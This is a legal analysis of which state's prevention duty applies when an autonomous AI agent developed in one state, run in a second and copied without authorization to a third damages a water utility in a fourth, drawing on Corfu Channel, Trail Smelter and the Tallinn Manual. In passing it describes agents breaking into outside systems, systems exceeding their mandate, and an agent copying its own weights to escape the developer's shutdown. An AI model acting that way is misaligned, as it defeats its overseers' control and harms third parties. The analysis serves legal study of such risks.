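# Which State Must Prevent Harm When an Autonomous AI System Runs Across Borders

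## The prevention duty and how an AI system comes to run in several states

The prevention duty is a rule of international law that requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities within its reach from seriously harming other states. The classic cases involve physical pollution, such as smelter fumes that drift over a border or chemicals that a river carries into the next country. The polluter is usually a private company doing lawful business. The government's role is to know about the business, regulate it and enforce the rules.

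An autonomous AI system is software that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The duty to prevent cross-border harm developed around factories, and it is hard to apply to such a system because a company in one country can build it, machines in a second can run it, and the damage can fall in a third. Anyone judging whether a government took enough care must first work out which government had the duty.

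The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles with commentary from the United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law. Although it is not a treaty, and states disagree about how far any duty to prevent harm covers harm done through computer networks, the articles provide useful vocabulary. They place the duty on the "state of origin", the state whose territory, jurisdiction or control covers the place or activity from which the danger comes. Article 3 requires that state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states, or at least to minimize the risk. The Commission set a fairly low bar for "significant" harm, which must be more than detectable but need not be "serious".

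### Attribution and prevention

A state can be responsible for damage abroad through attribution, which means that international law treats the harmful conduct as the state's own act. If ministry officials direct an AI agent against a neighbour's power grid, the state is responsible for the attack itself because its officials carried it out. The same can be true when private hackers act on the state's instructions.

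States are seldom responsible for private conduct itself, but under the prevention duty they may be responsible for their own failure to take care. In 1986 Sandoz, a private company, polluted the Rhine, which led to a dispute between Germany and Switzerland. Sandoz's conduct was not an act of the Swiss state. But according to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged its own lack of due diligence in failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident.

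Attribution is still required in a case like this one. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the companion text on what follows when a state breaks its obligations, gives two elements of a wrongful act: conduct attributable to the state, and a breach of one of the state's obligations. An omission counts as conduct, and the Commission found claims over omissions at least as numerous as claims over positive acts. In the Rhine affair, the conduct attributable to Switzerland was its authorities' omission, not the company's pollution. In a 2002 decision reproduced in a United Nations compilation, an arbitral committee likewise noted that every claim against a state rests on attribution, and that whether the state's responsibility is strict or depends on due diligence is a separate issue.

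AI makes the distinction matter more. The International Law Commission reasoned that a state cannot act by itself, so every act of a state must involve a human act or omission. A computer program's output is not a human act or omission. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) reviews how scholars handle this problem when a state's own armed forces use autonomous systems. Bérénice Boutin traces the conduct back to the commander who decided to deploy the system, but finds no attribution once a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Paola Gaeta would attribute the conduct to the state even then, because a state actor deployed the system. Jaemin Lee suggests that an AI system might itself count as an "organ" or "entity" of the state, but Gupta finds no support for this reading in current law. For a system that has gone rogue, Gupta proposes the prevention route, in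 which the state is responsible for failing to stop the harm.

The debate over attribution hardly applies to commercial systems. No official deployed the system, so unless a government directed the company, there is no conduct to attribute to the state. If any state is responsible for the damage, it will nearly always be because it failed to take enough care to prevent it.

### A duty of effort

Due diligence is the standard of care in the prevention duty, and it requires reasonable effort but not a guaranteed result. According to the International Law Commission, a state's conduct determines whether it has complied, and a state that cannot remove the risk entirely must exert its best efforts to reduce it. Penelope Ridings, whom the Commission appointed in 2025 to lead a new study of the subject, likewise describes due diligence in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) as an obligation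 of conduct that requires a state to deploy adequate means and do its utmost. A state that took proper care has therefore complied even if another country suffers severe damage.

The duty is one of conduct because the state does not run the activity and cannot watch all of it. A duty of result would make every state liable for harm caused by any firm on its territory, however careful the state had been, and a state could protect itself only by forbidding anything dangerous. The Commission wanted to balance the interests of the states on both sides of the border. It limited the obligations so that they would not cover virtually every activity, and it accepted that the state of origin does not, in general, bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences.

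The International Law Commission measured risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so an operator's optimism is no defence. A state must also keep looking for risky activities. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. After that, continuing to operate it involves risk. A close parallel in AI would be a model that testers judged harmless at release but that later proves able to break into networks when given better tools.

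A state also cannot excuse a failure to prevent harm by pointing to gaps in its own laws. In 1872 the arbitrators in the Alabama case criticized Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. In a passage that Ridings quotes from the 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The Court also called the standard "stringent", though Ridings observes that it did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

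The effort required of a state varies from case to case. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists among the variables the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the likelihood and severity of the harm. Verfassungsblog's author concedes that this flexibility has a drawback for AI, since states may plead that they did their best or that no one could have predicted how an opaque system would behave. Gupta expects the plea to succeed in many cases, but he thinks a state would at least have to show that it had some regulation in place.

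Courts and governments have used "no-harm rule", "prevention" and "due diligence" almost interchangeably. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) suggested to his fellow Commission members that the no-harm rule is the broad foundation, the prevention principle is its elaboration in environmental law, and due diligence is the standard for judging compliance. The last point matters most here because it separates the prevention duty from the test of whether a state has met it.

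According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a state's ability to exercise due diligence in practice depends on whether it has power over the source of the risk and whether it knows of the risk or anticipates it. The same government normally meets both conditions for a chemical works on a river bank, but with an AI system, even locating the source is harder.

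### Weights, servers, agents and copies

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, and networks differ mostly in their weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Training requires a large data centre and a great deal of money, but it produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a disk small enough to carry in a coat pocket.

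The file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of servers with specialized chips (many chips at once for the largest models) and gives the model input. These servers use electricity, cost money by the hour, and are the only part of the system with a street address. Where the model runs can still change, because a cloud company may send a user's requests to a data centre in one country today and in another tomorrow.

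A model by itself only turns input into output. An AI agent is a model together with a program, often called a scaffold, that carries out the model's output as commands. The program sends the model a description of the task and what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, such as opening a web page or running a script. The program executes that step, reports the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI and published in Just Security, describes how such agents reach outside systems through application programming interfaces (the channels by which one program sends requests to another) and can write and execute their own code. Many agents work online, so their effects cross borders easily. An agent can do damage in a country without running on a machine there. It needs only a connection and either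 a password or a software flaw that makes the password unnecessary. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had entered outside organizations' systems.

A customer can run the scaffold on a laptop in one country while the model's weights are on servers in another. If the scaffold depends on the developer's servers for every step, the developer can stop the agent by refusing its requests. An agent that runs on its own copy of the weights on other machines does not depend on the developer, so the developer cannot stop it this way.

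A model's weights can be copied exactly, like any other computer file, without the approval of the company that trained the model. The company may own rights in the file, and copying it may be a crime, but a stolen copy will still run on a server with enough computing power. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An employee might also leak the weights, or an intruder might steal them. In principle, an AI agent with access to the file and to an outside server could copy the weights itself. Deleting the original does not affect a copy running elsewhere.

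### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, an AI system runs in one state and acts in another. For example, the developer and the servers are in the same country, and the agent damages a hospital's computers abroad. This is legally close to the Trail Smelter case, because the harm crosses a border and a single government has authority over both the company and the machines. It can still be difficult to establish what that government knew and whether it did enough.

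When a developer in one state runs its system on servers in another, the company and the servers are under different governments' jurisdiction. The developer's government can summon its directors, inspect its safety testing and fine it, but its police cannot enter a foreign data centre. The government where the servers are located can order the data centre's operator to cut the power, but it may know nothing about the model beyond the name on the rental contract. Still, the arrangement is deliberate and documented in a contract and invoices, so either government can find out about it by asking.

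When a copy is unauthorized, the developer did not choose where it runs and may not know the location. The owner of the machines may not know what they are running, and the government there may hear of it only when another government complains. Publishing weights openly is an intermediate case, because the developer has permitted copying in general without choosing where any particular copy runs.

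### States A, B, C and D

One example combines the three arrangements. A company with its seat in State A trains a model and builds an agent on it. It rents servers in State B and runs the agent there for its customers. A copy of the weights and the scaffold then moves to servers in State C without the company's authorization. The copied agent in State C enters the control system of a water utility in State D and disables it.

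| State | Role | What happens there | Who is within the government's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home state | The company designs and trains the system | The developer and its staff |
| B | Host state | The developer knowingly runs the system on rented servers | The data-centre operator and its machines |
| C | Receiving state | The copy runs without authorization | The owner of the machines, who may be unaware of the copy |
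| D | Injured state | The water utility fails | The victims |

In the example, no government ordered or wanted any of this, the developer had kept its weights private, and the damage is grave enough to count under any version of the duty. It leaves out the customer, who could easily be in a fifth state.

Before the copy leaves State B, the governments of A and B have most of the opportunities to prevent harm. They can require testing, security for the weights, or limits on what the agent may connect to. After it leaves, the relevant machines are in State C, whose government had no part in those decisions.

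### Territory, jurisdiction and control

The International Law Commission's articles offer three links between a state and a dangerous activity. The clearest is territory, which the Commission treated as the dominant link. A state must meet the duty for activities that take place on its soil. This seems to place the duty on State B while the system runs on the rented servers, and on State C once the copy is running. The articles also cover the state where someone plans an activity, which gives some territorial basis for applying the duty to State A, where the engineers work. Oyarzábal doubts that a strictly territorial view suits cyberspace.

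Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make or enforce rules for people and things. A state can have jurisdiction outside its territory, for example over a ship that flies its flag on the high seas. Here State A is the natural candidate for jurisdiction, since its law governs the company wherever the company rents servers.

Control means actual power. The International Law Commission's commentary applies the term mainly to a state that governs a place without legal title, such as an occupying power, and the example involves no occupation. If control also includes the practical ability to stop the machine, State A seems to have it at the start, because the developer can shut its own system down and State A can order it to do so. State B could also have the system shut down through the data-centre operator. Once the copy is running in State C, neither the developer nor the operator in State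 B can switch it off. On this reading, control then lies with the government of State C, provided that someone there can find out which machines are running the copy.

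## Whether international law binds states to prevent harm done by software

No international court has held a state responsible for failing to stop harmful software. Treaties on cybercrime require their parties to outlaw hacking and help one another's investigators, but they impose no general duty to prevent damage abroad. Lawyers who think international law does impose such a duty for software therefore rely on older cases about naval mines, smelter fumes and a pulp mill.

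Those cases support two rules, which can place the duty to prevent harm on different states. Under the first, a state must not knowingly tolerate harmful acts on its territory. In the AI example, this points to State B, where the developer rents servers, and State C, where the copy runs. The second rule covers foreseeable risks from activities within a state's jurisdiction or control, and may also apply to State A, which governs the developer.

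### The Corfu Channel case

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, but could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the mines and had warned no one. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without its lookouts noticing.

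The 1949 judgment gave several grounds for Albania's duty, including the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Ridings thinks the Court treated due diligence as having become a specific duty. She finds that many governments have returned to the Court's formula in their statements on cyberspace.

Under Corfu Channel, a state's duty depends on its territory and its knowledge of what is happening there. The duty applies no matter who carried out the act, so it suits cases where nobody can identify the person behind a program, or where no person directed it. But the rule does not naturally extend to State A, where the company trains its model, because the training violates no other state's rights and the harmful act takes place on machines elsewhere.

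The phrase "contrary to the rights of other States" is hard to apply to private software. If an agent breaks into a company in State D, it may cause damage and someone may have committed a crime under D's law, but the break-in may not violate any right D has under international law. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, observe that most of the acts covered by the Corfu Channel rule are internationally wrongful acts, which normally means acts of states. Ridings lists the same problem among those she has to solve, asking which rights would trigger a duty not to harm the rights of other states, if there is such a duty.

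D's sovereignty over its territory is the right most plausibly at stake when the agent disables the water utility. A state that used its own hackers to shut down the utility would arguably violate that sovereignty, so a host state that knowingly lets a private system do the same allows its territory to be used against D's rights. This argument is open to dispute because Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that cyber operations can break. The argument is weaker still if the agent only copies a private firm's customer records.

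### The no-harm rule

The second line of authority began with the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. Sulphur dioxide from a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the border, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for the earlier damage, so much of the final award, in 1941, set conditions for the smelter's future operation. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let it be used, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

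The smelter was a lawful business whose ordinary operation created the risk, and Canada had to see that the company reduced it. The tribunal did not look for a hostile act that Canada knew about. The holding refers to territory, but Coco and de Souza Dias quote a broader passage from the award about a state's duty to protect others from injurious acts by individuals "from within their jurisdiction". The tribunal had no reason to choose between territory and jurisdiction, since the company and its chimneys were both in Canada.

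The International Court of Justice used the wider language in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which recognized a general obligation of states to ensure that activities "within their jurisdiction and control" respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of such weapons, and the Court did not accept some states' argument that environmental law forbids it.

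This 1996 wording ties the state to an activity rather than a place, unlike the Trail Smelter holding, so it could reach State A even when the developer's servers are abroad. The word "and" might be read to require both jurisdiction and control, although the International Law Commission wrote "or" in its 2001 articles. The Court was not deciding a dispute over a particular source of harm, so it did not have to say how far the wording extends. Advisory opinions also do not bind states, however much weight lawyers give them.

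Fourteen years later, in the Pulp Mills case, the Court decided a real dispute over a source of pollution. Uruguay had authorized two mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms part of the border with Argentina. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not consulted it properly under a 1975 treaty on the river, and that the one mill built was polluting the water. The Court agreed with the first complaint but rejected the second, because Argentina had not proved that Uruguay had failed in its duty to prevent pollution.

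In its 2010 judgment, the Court treated prevention as a rule of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they are legally obliged to. Quoting Corfu Channel, the Court said the rule originated in the due diligence that a state owes in its own territory. A state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities "in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction" from causing significant damage to another state's environment. The Court required vigilance over private as well as public operators, and an environmental impact assessment before a project that may cause significant harm across a border.

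"Any area under its jurisdiction" is narrower than the 1996 wording. State A may have jurisdiction over a company that rents machines in State B, but the data centre in B is not an area under A's jurisdiction. In the mill case, a Finnish company had set up the Uruguayan companies that built and ran the mill, but Argentina sued Uruguay, and the Court did not have to consider whether Finland owed Argentina anything.

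State A could still be brought under the no-harm rule by either of two arguments. The first is that the risky activity is the company's worldwide business, over which A has legal power. The second relies on what the company does inside A, where its staff design the agent, test it and decide to release it. The second fits the Court's territorial language better, and the planning link in the Commission's 2001 articles supports it. Neither argument has succeeded in a case where a company of one state caused damage from machines in another.

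The no-harm rule can also take effect earlier than the Corfu Channel rule. Corfu Channel obliges State C to act once it has the required knowledge of the copy on its territory. The no-harm rule applies as soon as the risk is foreseeable, so it can require a government to insist on testing and security before a system escapes. This makes it more useful for AI, but its main authorities concern the environment, and the Commission attached a further limit.

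### Harm through "physical consequences"

The Commission's 2001 articles apply only to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission set this limit to keep the project manageable by excluding harm from monetary, economic and social policy. Without it, a government that raised interest rates might have been responsible for unemployment in a neighbouring country. The Commission's reasons for the limit do not address computers. It also declined to attach a list of hazardous activities, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make the list out of date.

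But its commentary makes the limit stricter. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion because the stockpile's contents are explosive. They don't cover damage from using the weapons in a war, because that damage would not be a consequence of storing them.

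An intrusion into a server in State D is hard to fit into this scheme. A data centre has physical qualities, such as the heat it gives off, but the intrusion results from instructions that a machine in D accepts and carries out, not from those qualities. If the agent only reads or copies files, it causes no physical damage. A power failure seems to fit better, because hospitals lose electricity and equipment may burn out. A strict reader would still object that the activity was connected to the damage by a message, and could compare using an AI agent for an attack to firing stored weapons.

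The argument for including software can start from the text of Article 1, which refers to consequences. A blackout is a physical consequence whatever caused it. Counting signals in a cable and charges in a memory chip as physical consequences too would make the article too broad, since it would then cover bank transfers and much of the economic harm that the Commission meant to exclude.

The stockpile example offers a better argument. The stockpile falls within the articles because it could explode, and that would take no further human decision. The same is true of the damage when an autonomous agent goes beyond its task. An agent that can run commands on other people's machines carries this risk in normal operation, much as explosives do in storage. On this view, the articles would cover the stopped pumps of the water utility in State D, but not stolen records, unless the theft led to injury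 or damage to property.

It seems most defensible to read the text as covering the power failure but not the mere intrusion, because this still excludes economic policy without making coverage depend on how the harm travels. This reading remains an inference, since the text was written with factories and reservoirs in mind.

Harm outside the 2001 articles may still fall under customary law. In 2011 the Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Union, issued a recommendation that applied the no-harm principle to the internet. Coco and de Souza Dias report that, under its explanatory memorandum, states should take reasonable measures against significant cross-border disruption of the internet's infrastructure, even if there is no physical damage. The recommendation is not binding, but it shows that governments had already applied the principle beyond pollution.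 Corfu Channel does not require physical consequences either. For a pure intrusion, State B or C might therefore owe a duty under Corfu Channel while State A owed none under the no-harm rule.

### The voluntary norm at the United Nations

Governments have negotiated over computer security at the United Nations for two decades, mainly through groups of governmental experts and later through a working group open to every state. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) finds "certain expectations regarding due diligence" in the experts' 2013 report. In 2015 the experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology, which is close to the rule in Corfu Channel. However, they used the word "should" and listed this as one of several voluntary, non-binding norms.

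According to UNIDIR, the experts' 2021 report explained that, under the norm, a state should not permit another state or a non-state actor to use technology within its territory to commit such acts. Once a state is aware of such an act, or has been notified of one in good faith, it should take appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop it. The report does not require a state to monitor all activity on the country's networks. The norm also applies to states whose territory the activity only passes through.

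The norm fits autonomous AI badly even as a voluntary standard. If a private developer's agent damages the utility in State D and no government directed it, the act is not attributable to any state, so there may be no internationally wrongful act for the host state to stop. The experts' mention of non-state actors suggests they wanted to cover private hackers, but they kept the phrase "internationally wrongful acts". Corfu Channel refers to the rights of other states, which leaves more room to cover an act that no state committed.

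The norm is based only on territory and does not address a company's home state, so making it binding law would not settle whether State A has a duty.

The UN Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that ran from 2021 to 2025 left the norm's status unchanged. Its final report reaffirmed the eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms" from the earlier rounds.

### What governments accept

France takes one of the clearest positions in favour of a binding rule. In a passage that Coco and de Souza Dias quote, it affirms that states have an "obligation" not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally unlawful cyber acts against third states. France extends the obligation to the online activity of private actors who are on a state's territory or subject to its jurisdiction. The reference to jurisdiction is unusual and could mean that the obligation covers a developer whose servers are abroad,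 though France's main formula is still based on territory.

Estonia holds that states "have to make reasonable efforts" to ensure that nobody uses their territory to harm the rights of others. Finland considers the obligation clear. The Netherlands announced in 2019 that it regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and acknowledged that not all countries agree. Japan took a similar position in 2021. The African Union in January 2024 and the European Union in November 2024 adopted common positions that treat the duty as part of existing law, so its supporters are no longer just a handful of European governments.

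It is less clear whether Australia accepts a legal duty. It says that a state with sovereignty over objects and activities within its territory "necessarily shoulders corresponding responsibilities" to ensure that they do not harm other states. Coco and de Souza Dias read this as recognizing a legal duty, and the word "necessarily" supports their reading. But Australia has also written that a state which knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps, which is how governments usually phrase a voluntary norm. Both statements concern the state from whose territory the harm comes.

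The United States rejects the claim of a binding duty most broadly. In a 2021 submission to the UN experts, it said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* (the belief that a practice is legally required) needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law. Its objection therefore extends beyond cyberspace. The objection is especially important for AI because many of the most capable systems come from companies based in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes it the country most likely to be State A.

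Britain argued more narrowly the same year that states had called the 2015 norm non-binding, so there could not yet be enough practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, argued in 2020 that states cooperate against cyber threats voluntarily, for example through their national computer emergency teams, and that this does not show a sense of legal obligation. New Zealand was more tentative. In December 2020 it said it was "not yet convinced" that a duty specific to cyberspace had formed, and that any such duty should apply only when the host state has actual knowledge and should require only reasonable steps within its capacity. Coco and de Souza Dias also list Argentina among the sceptics.

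One objection to the British inference is that the UN experts accepted that their norms do not replace or alter states' existing legal obligations. A non-binding sentence about territory can therefore coexist with a binding rule on the same subject, just as a driver can pledge to obey a speed limit that is already law. Still, it is odd that governments chose "should" and kept it for a decade if they believed the binding rule already applied.

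Some of the reluctance to accept a binding duty comes from the consequences of breaching it. The American scholars Eric Jensen and Sean Watts warned in 2017 that such a duty could give victim states a legal basis for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to a wrong. A state might then face retaliation because its police were too slow to stop criminals from exploiting its networks. If an autonomous system caused the harm, the police might not even have a criminal to look for.

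A state can call for due diligence without believing that international law requires it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, EU members called on every country to exercise due diligence against attackers operating from its territory, and twelve other states joined them. Their statement referred to international law, but it does not establish that these states thought a failure to exercise due diligence would be unlawful.

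### The patchwork argument

Coco and de Souza Dias think the dispute over a special cyber rule has distracted lawyers. In their view, general rules of international law apply to every kind of state activity unless a more specific rule displaces them, so states do not need to show new practice each time a technology appears. Anyone who claims that governments have exempted cyberspace must prove it, and Coco and de Souza Dias find no evidence that they have.

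They identify four sets of existing duties that form a "patchwork": the Corfu Channel rule, the no-harm rule, duties to protect human rights, and duties under the law of armed conflict. On their account, due diligence is the standard of care within each. The duties differ in what harm they cover, how serious it must be, what link they require between the state and the harm, what the state must know, and what they expect of a state with limited means. For example, the Corfu Channel rule seems to cover only the acts of third parties, while the no-harm rule also covers harm that the state itself causes.

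State D has to rely mainly on the two general rules. Most duties under the law of armed conflict apply only in war. Human rights duties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and it is disputed whether residents of D come within the jurisdiction of A, B or C when an agent cuts off their water.

The argument is strong as a reply to Britain, which denies that a *specific* rule for cyberspace has formed, because Coco and de Souza Dias do not need one. They can cite Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel and ask why a computer should make a difference. The argument is weaker as a reply to the United States, which denies the *general* obligation said to apply by default. That denial is not easy to reconcile with the United States' own history. It was the claimant in Trail Smelter and, according to Coco and de Souza Dias, recognized a duty to prevent cybercrime in 2011. The United States can answer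 that rules on pollution and crime do not establish a duty to prevent every serious harm.

The default argument also cannot widen a rule beyond its terms. If the customary no-harm rule protects only the environment, or covers only physical consequences, those limits still apply in cyberspace. In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings framed the open question as whether the International Court of Justice has opened the way to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular duties. A general duty would cover software with little further argument.

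Under current law, the case for a binding duty is strongest when a host state knows that a system on its territory is seriously harming another state and can stop it. Corfu Channel directly supports that duty, and many governments accept that it applies in cyberspace. The case against State A's government is weaker because it depends on the wider reading of jurisdiction and on extending the no-harm rule from pollution to software, and the United States opposes it.

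### The Commission's new study

In 2025 the International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme as a separate topic. Ridings's outline for the project, *La diligence due en droit international* (2024), traced the duty to the idea that states must prevent the use of their territory for activities that harm others. Her first report (A/CN.4/792, March 2026) surveys material since the late nineteenth century and identifies questions for later work, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). According to UNIDIR, Ridings acknowledges that the duty's legal character is uncertain and proposes to look for elements common to different fields, potentially including information technology.

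The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the members debated the report from 30 June to 6 July. On the last day, Oyarzábal said the report had barely addressed whether due diligence is fundamentally about territory and relations between neighbours, or about how states should behave more generally. He mentioned a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, which discusses sovereignty and due diligence without mentioning territory or boundaries. If the Commission followed that approach, the location of the servers would matter less, and the case for a duty on State A would be stronger.

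Oyarzábal also warned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields. Environmental cases supply the most detailed practice, but parts of it may be too specific to pollution to apply elsewhere. *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014) set out to examine how far different fields share an understanding of due diligence, and Oyarzábal attributed the end of the study group to the lack of a workable method for comparing them. On digital technology, he said that a state with greater technical capability should be expected to know more about the risks.

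This is one member's view, and members sit as individual experts rather than as government delegates. Governments began debating the Commission's work in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October 2026, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The Commission had not yet given them a draft rule on due diligence to accept or reject.

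## Territory: states that host servers or carry traffic

An AI system runs on machines located in some country, and only that country's government may lawfully send officials into the building. They can seize the servers, order the operator to shut them down or have the electricity cut off. Other governments have to ask for help, because international law forbids police from acting on foreign soil without consent. A state can pass laws that apply to computers abroad, but *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) notes that such laws can be difficult to enforce and that other states may contest them.

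A state's exclusive power over its territory is also the oldest reason for placing the prevention duty on the host. In the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration between the United States and the Netherlands, the arbitrator treated the duty to protect other states' rights as a corollary of a state's rights over its own territory. State D cannot send its police into a data centre in State C, so it has to rely on C's government. C cannot reasonably keep foreign police out and also ignore the danger.

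Governments dispute the territorial link less than any other. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), more than 25 states had described due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. Most of them cited the territorial rule from *Corfu Channel*, and only Costa Rica and Norway referred to the principle of transboundary harm.

Even a government that denies a binding duty to prevent cross-border harm may expect the host state to stop it. In July 2021 President Biden warned President Putin that the United States would act against ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) in Russia if Russia did not. The gangs' attacks were not directly attributable to the Russian state. The warning did not show that the United States considered Russia legally accountable, and Just Security's *International Law’s Role in Combating Ransomware?* treats that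 question as open.

### The Tallinn Manual's rules

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt, contains the most detailed version of the territorial test. In it, a group of experts set out how they believed international law applies to cyber operations. The manual is not binding, although Coco and de Souza Dias observe that some governments have adopted its wording. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or computer infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take the measures feasible in the circumstances to end such an operation.

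As worded, Rule 6 applies to the state whose territory an operation uses, wherever the person behind it is. If an engineer in State A directs an agent on servers in State B, the operation uses B's territory. It arguably uses A's territory too while the engineer is giving instructions. An autonomous agent may need no instructions after launch, in which case the operation uses only B's territory from then on.

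The condition about other states' rights was a problem for the voluntary UN norm, because damage by a private company's agent may not be an internationally wrongful act. Coco and de Souza Dias report that the Tallinn commentary addresses this by extending Rule 6 to conduct that would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out itself. Rule 6 would then cover the attack on D's water utility if the same attack by C's own hackers would have violated D's sovereignty.

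The law is less settled on how serious the harm must be. Coco and de Souza Dias find no threshold of "serious adverse consequences" in Corfu Channel and think the experts borrowed it from the no-harm rule, but the Netherlands says such a threshold is generally accepted. Coco and de Souza Dias would still exclude trivial incidents, such as a brief defacement of an unimportant government website, because these may not violate anyone's rights. The failure of a water utility is serious enough on either view, but the outcome could depend on the threshold if an agent interrupts a few payments for an hour.

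To be responsible for failing to prevent harm, a state must also have been able to act. In the Tehran Hostages case of 1980, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy from the private attackers who seized it. UNIDIR points out that Iran both knew of the attack and had the capacity to act. A state that hosts servers usually has a crude form of this capacity, since it can disconnect the building that houses them.

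The experts' most important limit is that the rule covers only operations already under way or, at most, imminent. They rejected a general duty to prevent future operations, citing the speed and frequency of harmful operations online and the threat that constant monitoring would pose to privacy. On this reading, State B need not examine the developer's agent before it goes into service. The copy's departure for State C would not trigger a duty towards D either, because the copy may not yet be about to attack anyone.

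Coco and de Souza Dias reject limiting the duty to emergencies, because it already adjusts to what each state can do. They would apply it once a state knows or should know of a serious risk, however remote in time. State B might then have to act on credible evidence that the agent is prone to break into outside networks. They add that a state breaches the duty only if the harm happens, so B could neglect its duty for years without becoming responsible.

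Their view seems the better reading of Corfu Channel, where Albania was at fault for failing to warn ships before they reached the mines. But that danger was specific and immediate, so the case gives much less support for requiring a host state to vet every capable AI system on its territory. A state that wanted to impose such a duty on B would do better to rely on the no-harm rule.

### What the state must know

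A state has actual knowledge when its officials know about the operation, perhaps because a data-centre company has reported it. It has constructive knowledge when they don't know but should. Coco and de Souza Dias accept either. New Zealand requires actual knowledge, which would make it easier for a badly informed government to escape responsibility.

In Corfu Channel, as UNIDIR notes, the Court held that the presence of a source of harm on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. Knowledge may be harder to prove for data centres, since few governments watch them as closely as Albania watched the strait.

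The UN experts' 2021 formula is more practical because notice in good faith counts, so an injured state can supply the missing knowledge. Suppose engineers at D's water utility find the network address the commands came from. Public registries show which company holds the address. D's government sends the address and the times of the intrusion to State C, whose officials can ask the company which machine was using the address and who had rented that machine. C may need time to check the claim, but it can no longer plead ignorance. If the machine is a relay, which passes traffic on and hides its origin, the inquiry has to start again, often in another country.

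Coco and de Souza Dias find that the Corfu Channel rule does not require states to look for harmful acts, just as the UN norm does not require general monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with constructive knowledge (what a state should have known), since officials who never look will seldom find anything. Coco and de Souza Dias address this with a separate duty to maintain a minimum of government machinery, including adequate laws against cybercrime. They think this is probably an obligation of result, so a state that has no such machinery cannot excuse itself by saying that it tried. The minimum depends on the state's money and staff.

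On that basis, a state "should have known" what a government with reasonable institutions would have learned. If a cloud company in State C reported a suspicious system but C had no office to read the report, C should have known about the system. If neither the company nor anyone else noticed the copy, C probably had no constructive knowledge of it before D's complaint arrived.

The standard is higher for a state that monitors its networks closely. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that a government with technology for anticipating malicious operations must use it as far as possible, within the limits of human rights law. They cite laws or strategies in China, Britain and Japan that provide for threat monitoring. A government might therefore avoid monitoring to limit its obligations, and the duty to maintain minimum machinery only partly removes that incentive.

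Some scholars would also presume that a state knows about an operation coming from non-commercial machines under its government's exclusive control, unless the government can show otherwise. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg proposed this in 2012, and Coco and de Souza Dias mention his proposal. The presumption would apply to an unauthorized copy of an AI system on a government-run supercomputer, but not to one on an ordinary commercial cloud.

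### States that only carry traffic

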